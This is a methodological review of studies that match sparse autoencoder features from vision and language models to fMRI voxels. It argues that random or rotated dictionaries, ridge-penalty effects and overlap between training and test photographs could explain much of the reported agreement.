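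The tildes mark that both sets of values are rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, so the cosine is essentially a correlation. Each voxel gets the feature with the highest $s_{vk}$, and the weights of the chosen features make up what the researchers call the voxel dictionary.

For comparison, they trained an ordinary encoding model on each layer. The table gives averages over the eight participants. The last column is an RSA score between the voxel dictionary and the encoding model's weights.

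| Model | Mean best match | Trained encoder | RSA with encoder weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.233 | 0.275 | 0.188 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 0.231 | 0.190 | 0.357 |
| MAE | 0.225 | 0.223 | 0.501 |
| DINOv2 | 0.216 | 0.264 | 0.194 |
| ImageNet transformer | 0.207 | 0.259 | 0.216 |
| SAM | 0.198 | 0.242 | 0.371 |

The highest similarity for any voxel was 0.76, in the first participant. The researchers give this as the maximum over all six models, so it should equal the best score of any single model for that participant, but that score was 0.64. There is a similar gap of roughly 0.1 for all eight participants.

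The averages are more informative, but they depend heavily on the participant. CLIP ViT-B/16 averaged 0.281 in one person and 0.188 in another, a larger gap than between the best and worst models. The trained encoder also scored highest and lowest in the same two people. Since the researchers did not divide the scores by a noise ceiling, much of this variation probably comes from differences in how noisy each person's recordings were.

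### A comparison without the sparse code

The researchers left the ReLU out of the formula for $a_{ik}$ to match the scaling of the fMRI data, but they could instead have applied it and then rescaled the activations. Without the ReLU, $a_{ik}$ is just a weighted sum of the layer's activations, and the researchers compare it with the fMRI data whether or not the feature is active.

Suppose a feature has values of −5, −4, −3, −2 and −1 on five photographs before the ReLU. After the ReLU it is zero on all five, so it contributes nothing to the SAE's description of them. But a voxel with responses of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 would match the pre-ReLU values perfectly. Sparse features are inactive on most images, so most of the values used in each match come from images where the feature is inactive.

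SAE-BrainMap therefore tests the directions that the SAE's encoder learned, not the sparse code. This could still be useful, since sparsity shaped those directions during training, but it would need a comparison with directions that training did not shape.

### The best of many directions

Each voxel's score is also the highest of thousands of correlations, and a search that large can find a high correlation even among candidates unrelated to the voxel. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) addresses the same problem in genetics, where researchers search thousands of genes for a few that predict an outcome. It proposes comparing the highest correlation found with the distribution of the highest correlation that the same search would find among unrelated variables.

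The following calculation is an illustration, not a result from SAE-BrainMap. Suppose first that the features are pure noise. According to *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017), the squared correlation between two unrelated Gaussian variables measured on $n$ images follows a Beta distribution:

$$r^2 \sim \text{Beta}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{n-2}{2}\right)$$

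For 9,000 images, $r$ is nearly normal with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{9000} \approx 0.0105$. The largest of 12,288 independent standard normal values is about 3.9 on average, so the best match would be about $3.9 \times 0.0105 = 0.04$. SAE-BrainMap also picks the best layer for each voxel, which in a twelve-layer transformer increases the number of candidate features to 147,456 but raises the best match only to about 0.05. The observed average of 0.233 is far higher, so chance correlations between noise and voxels cannot explain it.

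A match alone is too easy a standard, because even a random direction in CLIP's activation space can match a voxel. Any direction gives a number that will be somewhat higher or lower for photographs with people, indoor scenes or bright colours, and voxels respond to such things too. We can credit the SAE for a match only if we know how well random directions through the same activations would have done.

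Suppose that a layer's activations vary equally along $D$ independent directions, and that the best weighted sum of them correlates with a voxel at $R$. A direction at an angle $\theta$ to that best sum then correlates with the voxel at

$$r = R\cos\theta$$

For random directions, $\cos^2\theta$ follows a Beta distribution with parameters $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and $\tfrac{D-1}{2}$, which is the earlier noise distribution with $D+1$ in place of $n$. If $D$ is 100, the cosines spread as widely as noise correlations would with 101 images, and the largest of 12,288 cosines is about 0.38. With $R = 0.5$, the best random direction then has a correlation of about 0.19 with the voxel, or 0.21 if the search covers twelve such layers.

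Scanning people for longer would not lower this number. Choosing each voxel's feature on one set of images and scoring it on another would remove only the small contribution from noise. The random direction does predict the voxel, because it partly aligns with the right combination of activations.

Both $D$ and $R$ are assumptions. A real layer varies much more along some directions than others, so 768 activations can behave like far fewer that vary equally. $R$ also differs from voxel to voxel. The next table gives the expected best match among 12,288 random directions for other values of $D$ and $R$.

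| Effective dimensions ($D$) | Largest cosine | Best match if $R = 0.3$ | Best match if $R = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 300 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 768 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

CLIP's 0.233 is higher than most of these values but lower than one. The researchers' encoder scores would appear to support their case if the 0.275 of CLIP's trained encoder were the best that a weighted sum could do. The matched features would then reach 85% of that maximum, far more than the 38% expected of random directions in 100 dimensions.

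The true $R$ is higher than the encoder scores, though, by an unknown amount. Without the ReLU, a single feature is a weighted sum of activations, so the best weighted sum must score at least as high on the same images. But for the CLIP ResNet-50, the single features averaged 0.231 and the trained encoder 0.190, and MAE's encoder also scored slightly lower than its single features. The encoders were trained on shifted copies of the photographs with added pixel noise, which may have made them less accurate, while the features had the advantage of being scored on the same images used to select them.

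Only testing a random dictionary can replace these guesses with a measurement. The 2025 version does not include this test in its main experiments or its ten appendices. Adding it would take little work, because the researchers have released their trained models and code on the *SAEs-BrainMap* page of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched single raw units from twelve language models to single voxels. The brain data were fMRI responses to written sentences in two experiments. For each voxel, they found the best-matching unit on some of the sentences and measured the match on the rest. They then applied a random rotation to each model's axes and repeated the search.

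Rotating the models' units into arbitrary mixtures lowered the average match with voxels from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other. The match fell for all twelve models in both experiments, so the original units do match voxels better than arbitrary mixtures do. But 83% of the match remained after rotation in the first experiment and 73% in the second, so arbitrary mixtures could produce most of the apparent agreement between single units and voxels.

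These percentages do not carry over to SAE features in vision models, which might match voxels better than raw units do. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, asked whether the tuning of individual units matters in vision. De Varda and colleagues report that later work by Khosla's group found that the original axes of vision networks agree better with sensory cortices than rotated axes do, which gives some reason for optimism. SAE-BrainMap may have found a similar advantage for learned features, but a mean best match of 0.233 isn't enough to tell how large it is.

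### Encoder weights as ground truth

The RSA column in the first table was meant to show that the matches preserve the brain's functional organisation. Here RSA compares pairs of voxels instead of the usual pairs of images. The researchers had two vectors for each voxel, the weights of its assigned feature and the weights the trained encoder had learned for it. They treated the encoder weights as the ground truth about what each voxel does.

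The encoder learns those weights from the model's activations and the voxel's responses. The matching procedure uses the same data to pick a feature, so the weights are not an independent source of information about the brain. Two voxels with identical responses to every photograph would get the same encoder weights (apart from random variation in training) and the same feature, whatever dictionary was used, even a random one.

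The same problem affects voxels that are only similar, but less strongly. In the illustration with 100 equal dimensions, a voxel's best random direction has a cosine of about 0.38 with its ideal encoder weights. For two voxels with different assigned directions, the expected cosine between those directions is about $0.38^2 = 0.14$ times the cosine between their encoder weights. Actual cosines scatter randomly around this value, so the assigned directions only partly preserve the order of the distances. If the cosines between pairs of encoder weights have a standard deviation of 0.2, they correlate with the cosines between assigned directions at about 0.3. If the standard deviation is 0.4, the correlation is about 0.5. The six models scored between 0.19 and 0.50.

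The single-voxel match scores also rank the models differently from RSA. CLIP ViT-B/16 has the best single-voxel matches and the lowest RSA score, while SAM has the worst matches and the second-highest RSA score. Across all six models, the rank correlation between the two measures is −0.37, which is consistent with no relationship given so few models. CLIP's last place in RSA is partly due to one participant, for whom it scored only 0.048, but its scores for the other seven are still well below those of MAE and SAM. The measures may disagree partly because RSA uses only the last layer, whereas the matches can come from any layer.

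Results in an appendix make it harder to accept the RSA ranking as a measure of shared function. The researchers examined the last-layer features closest to each brain region in every model. In MAE and SAM, the two models with the highest RSA scores, the features chosen for the body area EBA, the scene area RSC and the word area VWFA responded to simpler visual properties instead of bodies, scenes and words. A model's features can evidently agree with the encoder weights even if those matched to a region don't share its known preference.

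### Top images from face, body and food regions

The images that activate the features most are better evidence than the scores. For each of five regions, the researchers took the last-layer CLIP feature most similar to the region's voxels and found the five images in a separate collection that activated it most. These images showed faces for the FFA feature, bodies for the EBA, scenes for the RSC, words for the VWFA and food for a food-selective region.

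This result would probably be hard to get with a random dictionary. In the 100-dimensional example, the random direction closest to a face voxel's ideal weights still points mostly elsewhere, so unrelated properties would often determine which images ranked highest. The top images also depend on large positive values, which the ReLU keeps, so this part of the study does concern the features as the SAE uses them.

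The brain data support a narrower conclusion than they may appear to. SAE features often have coherent top images even when no brain data are used. If CLIP's dictionary contains a face feature, a search for the feature that best follows the FFA across thousands of everyday photographs has a good chance of finding it, but so does a search using the photographs' labels. The result supports using voxels to look up features, but it does not confirm that the feature tracks faces rather than something that accompanies them.

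For example, the food feature was also strongly similar to the early visual cortex. The researchers infer from this that perceiving food requires a lot of low-level information. Alternatively, pictures of food may share colours, textures or close-up framing, and both the feature and the early visual areas may respond to those. Testing photographs edited to change the colours but keep the food could separate the two explanations.

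In the later version, Mao selected the 100 features that correlated most with each region instead of relying on single examples. He then used CLIP and text prompts to judge whether the features' top images fitted the region's known preference. This makes a lucky example less of a concern, although it means that CLIP's own features are evaluated with a model much like the one they came from. Mao also draws a more modest conclusion, that the selectivity of a subset of features appears consistent with what neuroscientists know about the regions.

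### Layer order

SAE-BrainMap also assigns each voxel to the layer that contains its best-matching feature. Early layers are mostly matched to early visual areas, and later layers to regions such as the FFA and EBA. The researchers compared these maps with maps from two existing methods that don't use SAEs. One method picks the layer whose encoding model predicts the voxel best, and its maps had a similarity of 0.68 to 0.84 with the SAE-based maps for the five transformers.

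This agreement is a sensible check that the matching recovers known structure, but it isn't evidence for learned features over random ones. In the formula $r = R\cos\theta$, the best random direction has a higher $r$ in layers where $R$ is higher, so a random dictionary would also tend to match each voxel to the layer that predicts it best.

The other method is FactorTopy, from Yang, Gee and Shi's *Brain Decodes Deep Nets*. It learns which layer, image position and type of token best predict each voxel, and favours similar selections for neighbouring voxels. The similarity between SAE-BrainMap's maps and FactorTopy's was 0.69 for CLIP and 0.70 for the ImageNet transformer, but only 0.22 for MAE and SAM. For MAE, Yang and colleagues found the last layer missing from the brain map, whereas SAE-BrainMap assigned that layer to high-level visual cortex.

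Both groups also report a "hierarchy slope" but calculate it differently. Yang and colleagues place V1, V2 and V3, OPA and EBA at four equally spaced levels and fit a regression line to the layers chosen for the voxels in those regions. If the same layer were chosen for every voxel, the slope would be zero. The slope was 0.50 for CLIP ViT-B/16 but only 0.15 for the base-size version of SAM.

SAE-BrainMap calculates its slope as the cosine between a list of the voxels' layer numbers and a list with 0 for each early visual voxel and 1 for each high-level voxel. Neither list contains negative numbers, so the cosine can be high without any hierarchy. If every voxel matched the same layer, the cosine would equal the square root of the proportion of high-level voxels, which is 0.71 when half the voxels are high-level and 0.89 when 80% are. The reported values of 0.87 to 0.94 are therefore much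 weaker evidence of a hierarchy than regression slopes of the same size would be.

The researchers acknowledge that all these results are also limited because they trained every SAE with the same settings and did not examine how SAE size, training method, training length or training images affect the match with the brain. With a second SAE for the same layer, the same voxels might match quite different features, even if the average similarity hardly changed.

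## Predicting voxels by regression on features

An encoding model can predict a voxel's response from all the features together, even though the voxel may not follow any single feature. Longon and colleagues fitted such models to the NSD, using either a network's raw units or SAE features computed from those units as predictors. The SAE features predicted the voxels better, by 13.9% for one network and 3.5% for another. Longon and colleagues posted the study in October 2025 and published it in the proceedings of the UniReps workshop in 2026.

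The SAEs learned only from the networks' activity, so it isn't obvious why their features should predict the brain better than the units they came from. Longon and colleagues think this happens because an SAE undoes superposition. Their explanation starts from a problem with comparing two networks.

### The same features in different mixtures

Suppose two networks store the same features but mix them differently. Let $\mathbf{z}$ be the list of feature values for one image. Each unit has a recipe, a list of weights by which it mixes those values. If unit $i$ of the first network has the recipe $\mathbf{a}_i$ and unit $j$ of the second has $\mathbf{b}_j$, their responses to the image are

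$$p_i = \mathbf{a}_i^{\top}\mathbf{z}, \qquad q_j = \mathbf{b}_j^{\top}\mathbf{z}$$

If the features are uncorrelated and vary equally, and every recipe has length 1, the correlation between two units is just the inner product of their recipes:

$$\operatorname{corr}(p_i, q_j) = \mathbf{a}_i^{\top}\mathbf{b}_j$$

This gives the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rule. With three features, a mixed unit has feature weights $(1, 1, 1)/\sqrt{3}$ and a pure unit has $(1, 0, 0)$, so their inner product is 0.58. The score also falls when neither network is purer than the other. If one network pairs its features as (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on, and the other as (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on, a unit in one shares at most one feature with any unit in the other. With equal weights, the best match is then 0.50, even though both networks represent the same features.

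A low matching score can therefore mean that two networks have different features or that they mix the same features differently. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, can help distinguish these cases. If few features are present at once, and the mixing keeps different sparse patterns far enough apart, an ideal method can recover the features exactly. Networks that mix the same features differently would then match perfectly. Liu and colleagues estimate that this takes roughly $k \ln(n/k)$ units for $n$ features with $k$ present at a time. For 1,000 features with ten present, that is about 46 units, up to a constant factor. However, an SAE computes its features in a single pass and may not recover them as well as an ideal method would.

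Regression is less strict than matching because its weights can recombine the units, but it still predicts less well when a network has fewer units than features. Liu and colleagues' formula for regression implies that 100 units explain on average only about 10% of the variance of a target that mixes 1,000 features at random, a correlation of 0.32. If voxels are mixtures of this kind, separating a network's features could raise its brain scores without adding information to the network.

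### Networks whose features are known

Longon and colleagues first tried this on their small networks with 64 known features. Each feature was present in 10% of the examples, and the training loss gave some features more importance than others. The researchers could read each unit's mix of features directly from the weights, so they could measure how much the mixes differed between two networks. For each unit, they found the unit in the other network with the most similar mix, counting only features that both networks had stored. Almost every unit's best match had a similarity below 0.5.

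At all three network sizes, the SAE features followed the true features more closely than the raw units did. The SAE features also generally predicted the other network's raw units better than the first network's own raw units did. This comparison is fair because the target stays the same and only the predictors change.

However, these networks suit the theory unusually well. Their features are independent of each other, whereas in photographs collars tend to appear with faces. The researchers also gave each SAE exactly 64 features, the true number, but nobody knows the right number for a real layer. Liu and colleagues also used the true number in their simulations, where SAEs trained only on the units' activity scored nearly as well as SAEs that had seen the true features during training.

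### Real networks trained from different seeds

Longon and colleagues next studied two pairs of image networks, one of ResNet50s and one of ViT-B/16 transformers. The networks in each pair had the same design and ImageNet training but different random starting weights. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on one intermediate and one deep layer of each network, then compared the networks within each pair on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows the effect of replacing raw units with SAE features.

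| Comparison | ResNet50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Soft matching, intermediate layer | Lower | Higher |
| Soft matching, deep layer | Higher | Higher, by more than at the intermediate layer |
| Regression from SAE features to the twin's raw units | Generally higher | Generally higher |
| Regression from SAE features to the twin's SAE features | Lower | Lower |
| Regression to NSD voxels | 13.9% higher | 3.5% higher |

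The researchers suggest that the drop at ResNet50's intermediate layer may occur because the layer contains simpler features that the network has already separated, so the SAE's errors outweigh its benefits. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and they acknowledge that they can't directly check how real networks arrange their features. Without such a check, the superposition account is compatible with both a rise in one layer and a fall in another.

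Regression between two sets of SAE features scored lower than regression between raw units, which is harder to reconcile with the theory. If both SAEs had recovered the same features, each feature would have a match in the other network, and the score would be close to 1. Only the small networks with 32 units showed an improvement. Longon and colleagues attribute the lower scores to reconstruction errors, which build up when both sides go through an SAE, and to redundant features in the large dictionaries.

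Two other causes of the drop seem at least as likely. The SAEs may have learned partly different features, as SAEs with different starting points often do even on the same network. The targets are also harder to predict, because a TopK feature is zero on most images and switches on abruptly when it enters the top $K$, which a weighted sum cannot easily reproduce. If these causes explain the drop, it is weak evidence about whether the networks share features. The rise in soft matching is then also hard to interpret, because that comparison changes both populations too.

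### The gain on brain data

The researchers used the four NSD participants who had seen all 10,000 of their photographs three times. For each person, the researchers predicted between 7,000 and 9,000 voxels in the higher-level ventral stream, a broad strip along the underside of the brain. The predictors were raw activations or SAE features from the last block of a standard ResNet50 and a standard ViT-B/16. The researchers chose the ridge penalty from a wide range, scored the predictions with five-fold cross-validation, and divided the correlations by each person's mean noise ceiling.

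The 13.9% and 3.5% gains are for the first participant, and the other three showed very similar patterns. These are relative increases, so a score of 0.50 would rise to 0.57 for ResNet50 and to 0.52 for the transformer. Longon and colleagues consider even modest gains meaningful because brain data are so noisy.

The baseline for ResNet50 may have been weak. A convolutional network repeats its units at many positions across the image, and the researchers used only those at the centre. The SAE had the same restricted input, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that SAE features would beat an encoding model that used the whole layer.

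ResNet50's larger gain is also odd if superposition is the explanation. The last block of ResNet50 has 2,048 channels, while the transformer's class token has 768 activations. If the two networks stored similar numbers of features, the transformer would have to compress them more and should benefit more from separating them. But they may store different numbers, or the ResNet50 SAE may have been better.

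A larger problem is that ridge regression would show the same 13.9% gain if the SAE's features were rotated into meaningless mixtures. Longon and colleagues conclude that the features recovered by the SAE are "more neurally plausible" than the original units. Their result supports this conclusion for the set of features, but it cannot support it for the individual features, which an SAE is meant to find.

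### Three ways to predict better

Even the gain for the whole set may not come from separating features. The earlier example was a network with two units and three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. Suppose the network sees four images, one with none of the features and one with each feature alone, and a voxel responds only to the first feature. The best weighted sum of the two units, plus a constant, correlates with the voxel at 0.94. An SAE that recovered the three features would raise the correlation to 1, which is the gain Longon and colleagues have in mind.

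A nonlinear step can produce the same gain without finding the features. One in six random directions in this plane lies within 30 degrees of the first feature's direction. A ReLU makes such a direction active on the first feature's image and zero on the others, so it predicts the voxel perfectly. In a real layer, a random direction would almost never land so close to a feature, but the regression can combine thousands of random directions. SAE features are nonlinear functions of the activations, so a linear regression on them can fit patterns that it could not fit from the activations themselves. Any other large nonlinear expansion of the activations might allow this too.

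The ridge penalty is a third reason SAE features could predict voxels better, even if they add no new information. Consider a network with two independent patterns of activity, a strong one with variance 1 and a weak one with variance 0.01. With 100 training images and $\alpha = 10$, ridge regression keeps 91% of the weight it would give the strong pattern without the penalty, but only 9% for the weak one. If the voxel follows the weak pattern, the prediction suffers. If an SAE gave both patterns a variance of 1, the regression would keep 91% of the weight for each. The analyst could also lower $\alpha$, but the regression would then fit more noise with its other predictors.

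Longon and colleagues used a randomly initialised, untrained SAE as a control for these problems. It has the same design as the trained SAE, including the number of features and how many are active on each image. If the trained SAE predicts voxels clearly better, the gain can't come merely from having a large, sparse, nonlinear set of predictors. This would rule out the simplest version of the expansion explanation.

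The control would not resolve the problem of the penalty, because trained and random features distribute their variance differently. A trained SAE might amplify patterns that matter to the brain without isolating any of them. The control also would not rule out a learned expansion that suits photographs in general but divides them into the wrong features.

Longon and colleagues describe this control for the comparisons between networks, but for the NSD results they compare SAE features only with raw units and report no score for random SAEs. So the brain data, on which the claim about neural plausibility rests, leave all three explanations open. The researchers also say the SAE might be constructing new representations instead of separating existing ones.

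### How the spread of variance affects prediction

Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, worked out how much the distribution of variance matters. They split a model's responses to a set of images into principal components, which are uncorrelated patterns across the images. The variance of component $i$ is proportional to its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. The share of the neurons' response that lies along that component is $W_i$, the alignment. After training on $p$ images, the expected prediction error of ridge regression is

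$$E(p) = \frac{\kappa^2}{1-\gamma}\sum_i \frac{W_i}{(p\lambda_i + \kappa)^2}$$

where $\kappa$ and $\gamma$ depend on the penalty, the eigenvalues and $p$, but are the same for every component. Apart from the common factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, a component with $p\lambda_i = 9\kappa$ contributes only 1% of its share $W_i$ to the error, while one with $p\lambda_i = \kappa/9$ contributes 81%. A model predicts well if the brain's responses lie mostly along its strong components.

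Canatar and colleagues tested the formula on 516 layers from 32 networks, using recordings of single neurons in monkeys. The monkeys viewed 135 texture images during the V1 and V2 recordings, and 3,200 pictures of objects during the recordings from V4 and IT, two later visual areas. Predicted and measured errors agreed closely, with $R^2 = 0.97$ in V4 and IT and $R^2 = 0.90$ in V1 and V2.

Researchers can use this split to find out why one model predicts better than another. Trained networks predicted IT better than untrained ones did. To find out why, the researchers combined the eigenvalues from a trained ResNet50 with the alignment from an untrained one, then did the reverse. The error for IT was low whenever the alignment came from the trained network, whichever eigenvalues they used. In V1, training made only a small difference. When they made the same swap between early and late layers,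 the early layers' eigenvalues lowered the error in V1, whichever alignment they were paired with. A regression score can therefore improve for different reasons in different brain areas.

The same swap between SAE features and raw units, giving the raw units the SAE's eigenvalues without changing their alignment, would help explain the 13.9% gain. If the gain disappeared, the SAE's contribution would lie in the alignment. If the gain remained, that would suggest that it came from the penalty. Neither result would identify the individual features, because rotating them doesn't change the eigenvalues or the alignment.

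A larger dictionary doesn't necessarily predict better. Elmoznino and Bonner linked good predictions to high effective dimensionality, which measures how evenly a model's variance is spread over its components. But in Canatar and colleagues' data, effective dimensionality correlated poorly with prediction error. This fits the formula, since extra dimensions help only if the brain's responses lie along them.

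The formula also implies that the ranking of two models can depend on the number of training images. A regression learns mainly the strong components from a few images and learns more of the weak ones as images are added. Five-fold cross-validation on 10,000 photographs leaves about 8,000 for training. SAE features that outscore other features with 8,000 images might score lower than them with 1,000, or the reverse, so a curve of scores against training size would be more informative than a single percentage.

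Applying these results to fMRI takes some caution. Canatar and colleagues used the same tiny penalty for every model, whereas Longon and colleagues tuned theirs. The theory also treats the brain's responses as noise-free.

### Known networks in place of the brain

A more basic doubt is whether a high regression score identifies the right model. Nobody knows the right model of a real brain, so Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, replaced the brain with artificial networks whose designs they knew. The six candidates were three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18), CORnet-S (which has recurrent connections), a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer. Each served in turn as the "brain", with up to 3,000 units recorded per layer. The researchers then used ridge regression to predict those units' responses to 3,200 pictures of synthetic objects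 from each candidate's responses to the same pictures.

The conditions were far better than in a scanner because the recordings had no noise and one candidate always had the correct design, usually with different starting weights. That candidate had the highest median score in most layers, but in several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, a candidate with the wrong design scored higher. Someone who had recorded from ResNet18 might have concluded that it contained recurrent connections, because CORnet-S, a recurrent network, predicted some of its layers best.

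Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure similar to RSA, did better. The correct network always scored highest, though sometimes only narrowly, and the margin grew when the researchers used all the units instead of a sample. They then removed the target's exact design from the candidates and tried to tell only whether the target was convolutional or a transformer, using 12 networks of one kind and 14 of the other. Regression found no significant difference between the two kinds in three layers of VGG13, six of ResNet34 and one of a large transformer. CKA found no significant difference in one, seven and seven layers of those networks, respectively.

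The choice of pictures mattered too. Han and colleagues measured how clearly a score $s$ singles out the correct design with an identifiability index:

$$I = \frac{s_{\text{correct}} - \bar{s}_{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{correct}} + \bar{s}_{\text{other}}}$$

Objects, ImageNet photographs and web photographs all gave higher values than textures and noise, even in early layers. But the texture set had only 135 images, while each of the others had at least 3,000, so its size may explain part of the difference.

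Han and colleagues offer two readings of their results. The optimistic one is that regression and CKA identify designs reasonably well, and better in deeper layers. The pessimistic one is that they do so only under ideal conditions, and that the large differences between convolution and attention hardly affect the scores. Liu and colleagues argue that such measures are sound as measures of linear similarity between activities, but don't test whether two systems have the same features.

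That defence seems right, but it does not help a researcher who wants to validate a dictionary. Han and colleagues' experiment could be adapted to SAEs by using a network with known features in place of the brain and checking whether the true dictionary predicts its responses better than false ones do. With ridge regression, rotated copies of the true dictionary would predict them equally well.

In the same study, AlexNet predicted recordings from monkeys about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that regression scores may be near their useful limit. But the two AlexNets may score low because of superposition, with each network mixing the same features differently. Longon and colleagues found that SAE features generally predict a twin network's units better than raw units do, which is consistent with this explanation and means the limit may not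 be fixed.

### Test photographs that resemble the training photographs

Cross-validation keeps each test image out of the training set, but similar images can remain. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) examined this problem in the NSD for studies that do the reverse and reconstruct pictures from brain activity. When the researchers mapped the photographs by their CLIP text features, they found only about 40 clusters, with considerable overlap between the training and test sets. For a given test photograph, they could find training photographs that matched it in both subject and layout.

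With 40 clusters and 10,000 photographs, each cluster has 250 members on average. An encoding model could learn the average response to each cluster and nothing else. If differences between clusters accounted for half the variance in a voxel's signal, this model would reach a correlation of $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 71% of the noise ceiling. A dictionary with a few dozen crude features for categories such as baseball, kitchens and giraffes might therefore score well, regardless of what its thousands of other features represented.

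Raw units also benefit from the overlap, so it doesn't by itself explain why SAE features beat them. But sparse features that activate for one kind of scene may make the clusters easier for a linear regression to use, so part of the 13.9% could come from cleaner scene labels. Researchers could test this by holding out whole clusters instead of random photographs. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* cites Deeprecon, another brain dataset, whose designers deliberately used different object categories for training and testing.

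A stricter test uses images unlike any in the training set. Gifford, Cichy and colleagues (2025), in *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*, released the responses of the same eight NSD participants to 284 synthetic images. Researchers can fit an encoding model to a person's responses to natural photographs and test it on that person's responses to the synthetic images. Gifford and colleagues found that this reveals differences between brain models that tests on NSD photographs miss. Longon and colleagues used only the natural photographs, so their results don't show whether the gain would hold for synthetic images.

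With 284 images, the correlation for a single voxel has a standard error of about 0.06, which is larger than the transformer's gain over a starting score of 0.50. A test would have to combine many voxels and people. Failure would also be hard to interpret, because an SAE trained on photographs could not have learned features for artificial patterns. Success would be more informative, because it would show that the encoding model had learned more than which familiar scene a photograph resembles.

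### Images designed to drive a region

The best defence of encoding models comes from using them to control brain responses. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) fitted encoding models to the features of deep networks, generated images that maximised the predicted response of a chosen region, and showed them to people in a scanner. The targets were V3, the object-responsive area LO, and the FFA, EBA and RSC. In both participants, the targeted response was the highest in four of the five regions. Images made from the average prediction for four people also activated the intended regions across participants.

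This is much harder to achieve by exploiting similarities between training and test photographs, because the images are new and the researchers chose them for their predicted effect. It is good evidence that an encoding model can capture, at least roughly, what drives a region. The study used ordinary network features. The same procedure would work with an SAE, but it would not validate the individual features, because a rotated dictionary would lead to the same image.

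## Random and retrained dictionaries as controls

Researchers, mostly studying language models, have compared ordinary SAEs with three kinds of control dictionary. A *random dictionary* keeps the trained model but replaces some or all of the SAE's learned weights with random ones. An *SAE on an untrained model* is trained as usual, but on the activations of a network with random weights. A *retrained dictionary* uses the same model and data as the original SAE and differs only in the random seed that sets its starting weights.

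| Comparison | What an equal score would suggest |
|---|---|
| Random dictionary | Any large set of sparse features computed from this layer would do |
| SAE on an untrained model | The score comes from the images or the network's design, not from what the network learned |
| Retrained dictionary | The score is reproducible, though the features behind it may not be |

### Freezing parts of an SAE

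*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary SAEs with three partly random versions on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. In the Frozen Decoder version, the feature directions stay fixed at their random starting values while the encoder is trained. The Soft-Frozen Decoder version lets each direction move, as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting direction stays at 0.8 or above. In the Frozen Encoder version, the encoder keeps its random weights and only the decoder is trained.

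The table shows the scores for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 active features per token (a word or piece of a word).

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probing test picks the single feature that best separates texts with some property, such as a positive review, and measures how well that feature classifies new texts. Guessing scores 0.50. For causal editing, the researchers take a sentence such as "Paris is in France" and replace some feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model's output should now place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the target fact changes and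 how often the other facts stay the same. In another test, a language model wrote a description of each feature and then used it to predict where the feature was active. Its predictions were correct 90% of the time for the trained SAE and 88% for the Soft-Frozen Decoder.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these benchmarks are not enough to show that an SAE has found the model's features. They present this as a criticism of the benchmarks, not a rejection of SAEs. Their results support that conclusion but don't show that random features are as good as learned ones.

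The Soft-Frozen Decoder, the control that comes closest to the trained SAE, is less random than its name suggests. Its directions must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points, but such a direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to its starting point, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. In a layer with 2,304 activations, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given feature, so the 0.8 limit allows a lot of learning. When the researchers raised the limit to 0.95, which allows a cosine of 0.31, the probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681, so even a small amount of learning is enough to score nearly as well on these tests.

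An edit that changed nothing would still get an editing score of 0.5, the average of failing on the target fact (0) and succeeding on all the others (1). At layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama, the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the near-ties there are uninformative.

The Frozen Encoder is the most relevant version for brain tests because a voxel comparison uses only the feature activations, which come from the encoder. Both frozen-decoder versions have a trained encoder. With a random encoder, probing accuracy was 0.05 to 0.12 lower than with a trained SAE in all six combinations of layer and SAE type, but the random encoder still kept 60% to 80% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. De Varda and colleagues found a similar result when they rotated the units of language models, which kept 73% to 83% of the match with voxels. In both cases, learning improves the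 raw score, but most of that score can be reached without it.

Part of the near-tie may come from the benchmarks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the test suite that Korznikov and colleagues followed. He found that two of its measures should not be used, and that the others are noisier and worse at telling SAEs apart than researchers had assumed.

### How many known features an SAE recovers

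Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial activations made from known features. Three of the four SAE types explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, did better. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well even when most of its dictionary is wrong.

These percentages depend heavily on how the artificial data are made. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim et al., 2026) varied the number of true features and how unevenly they occur. With 3,072 equally common features, the directions in a TopK SAE had an average cosine of 0.98 with the true ones. With 12,288 features, the average fell to 0.18. Nobody knows which of these cases a layer of CLIP resembles.

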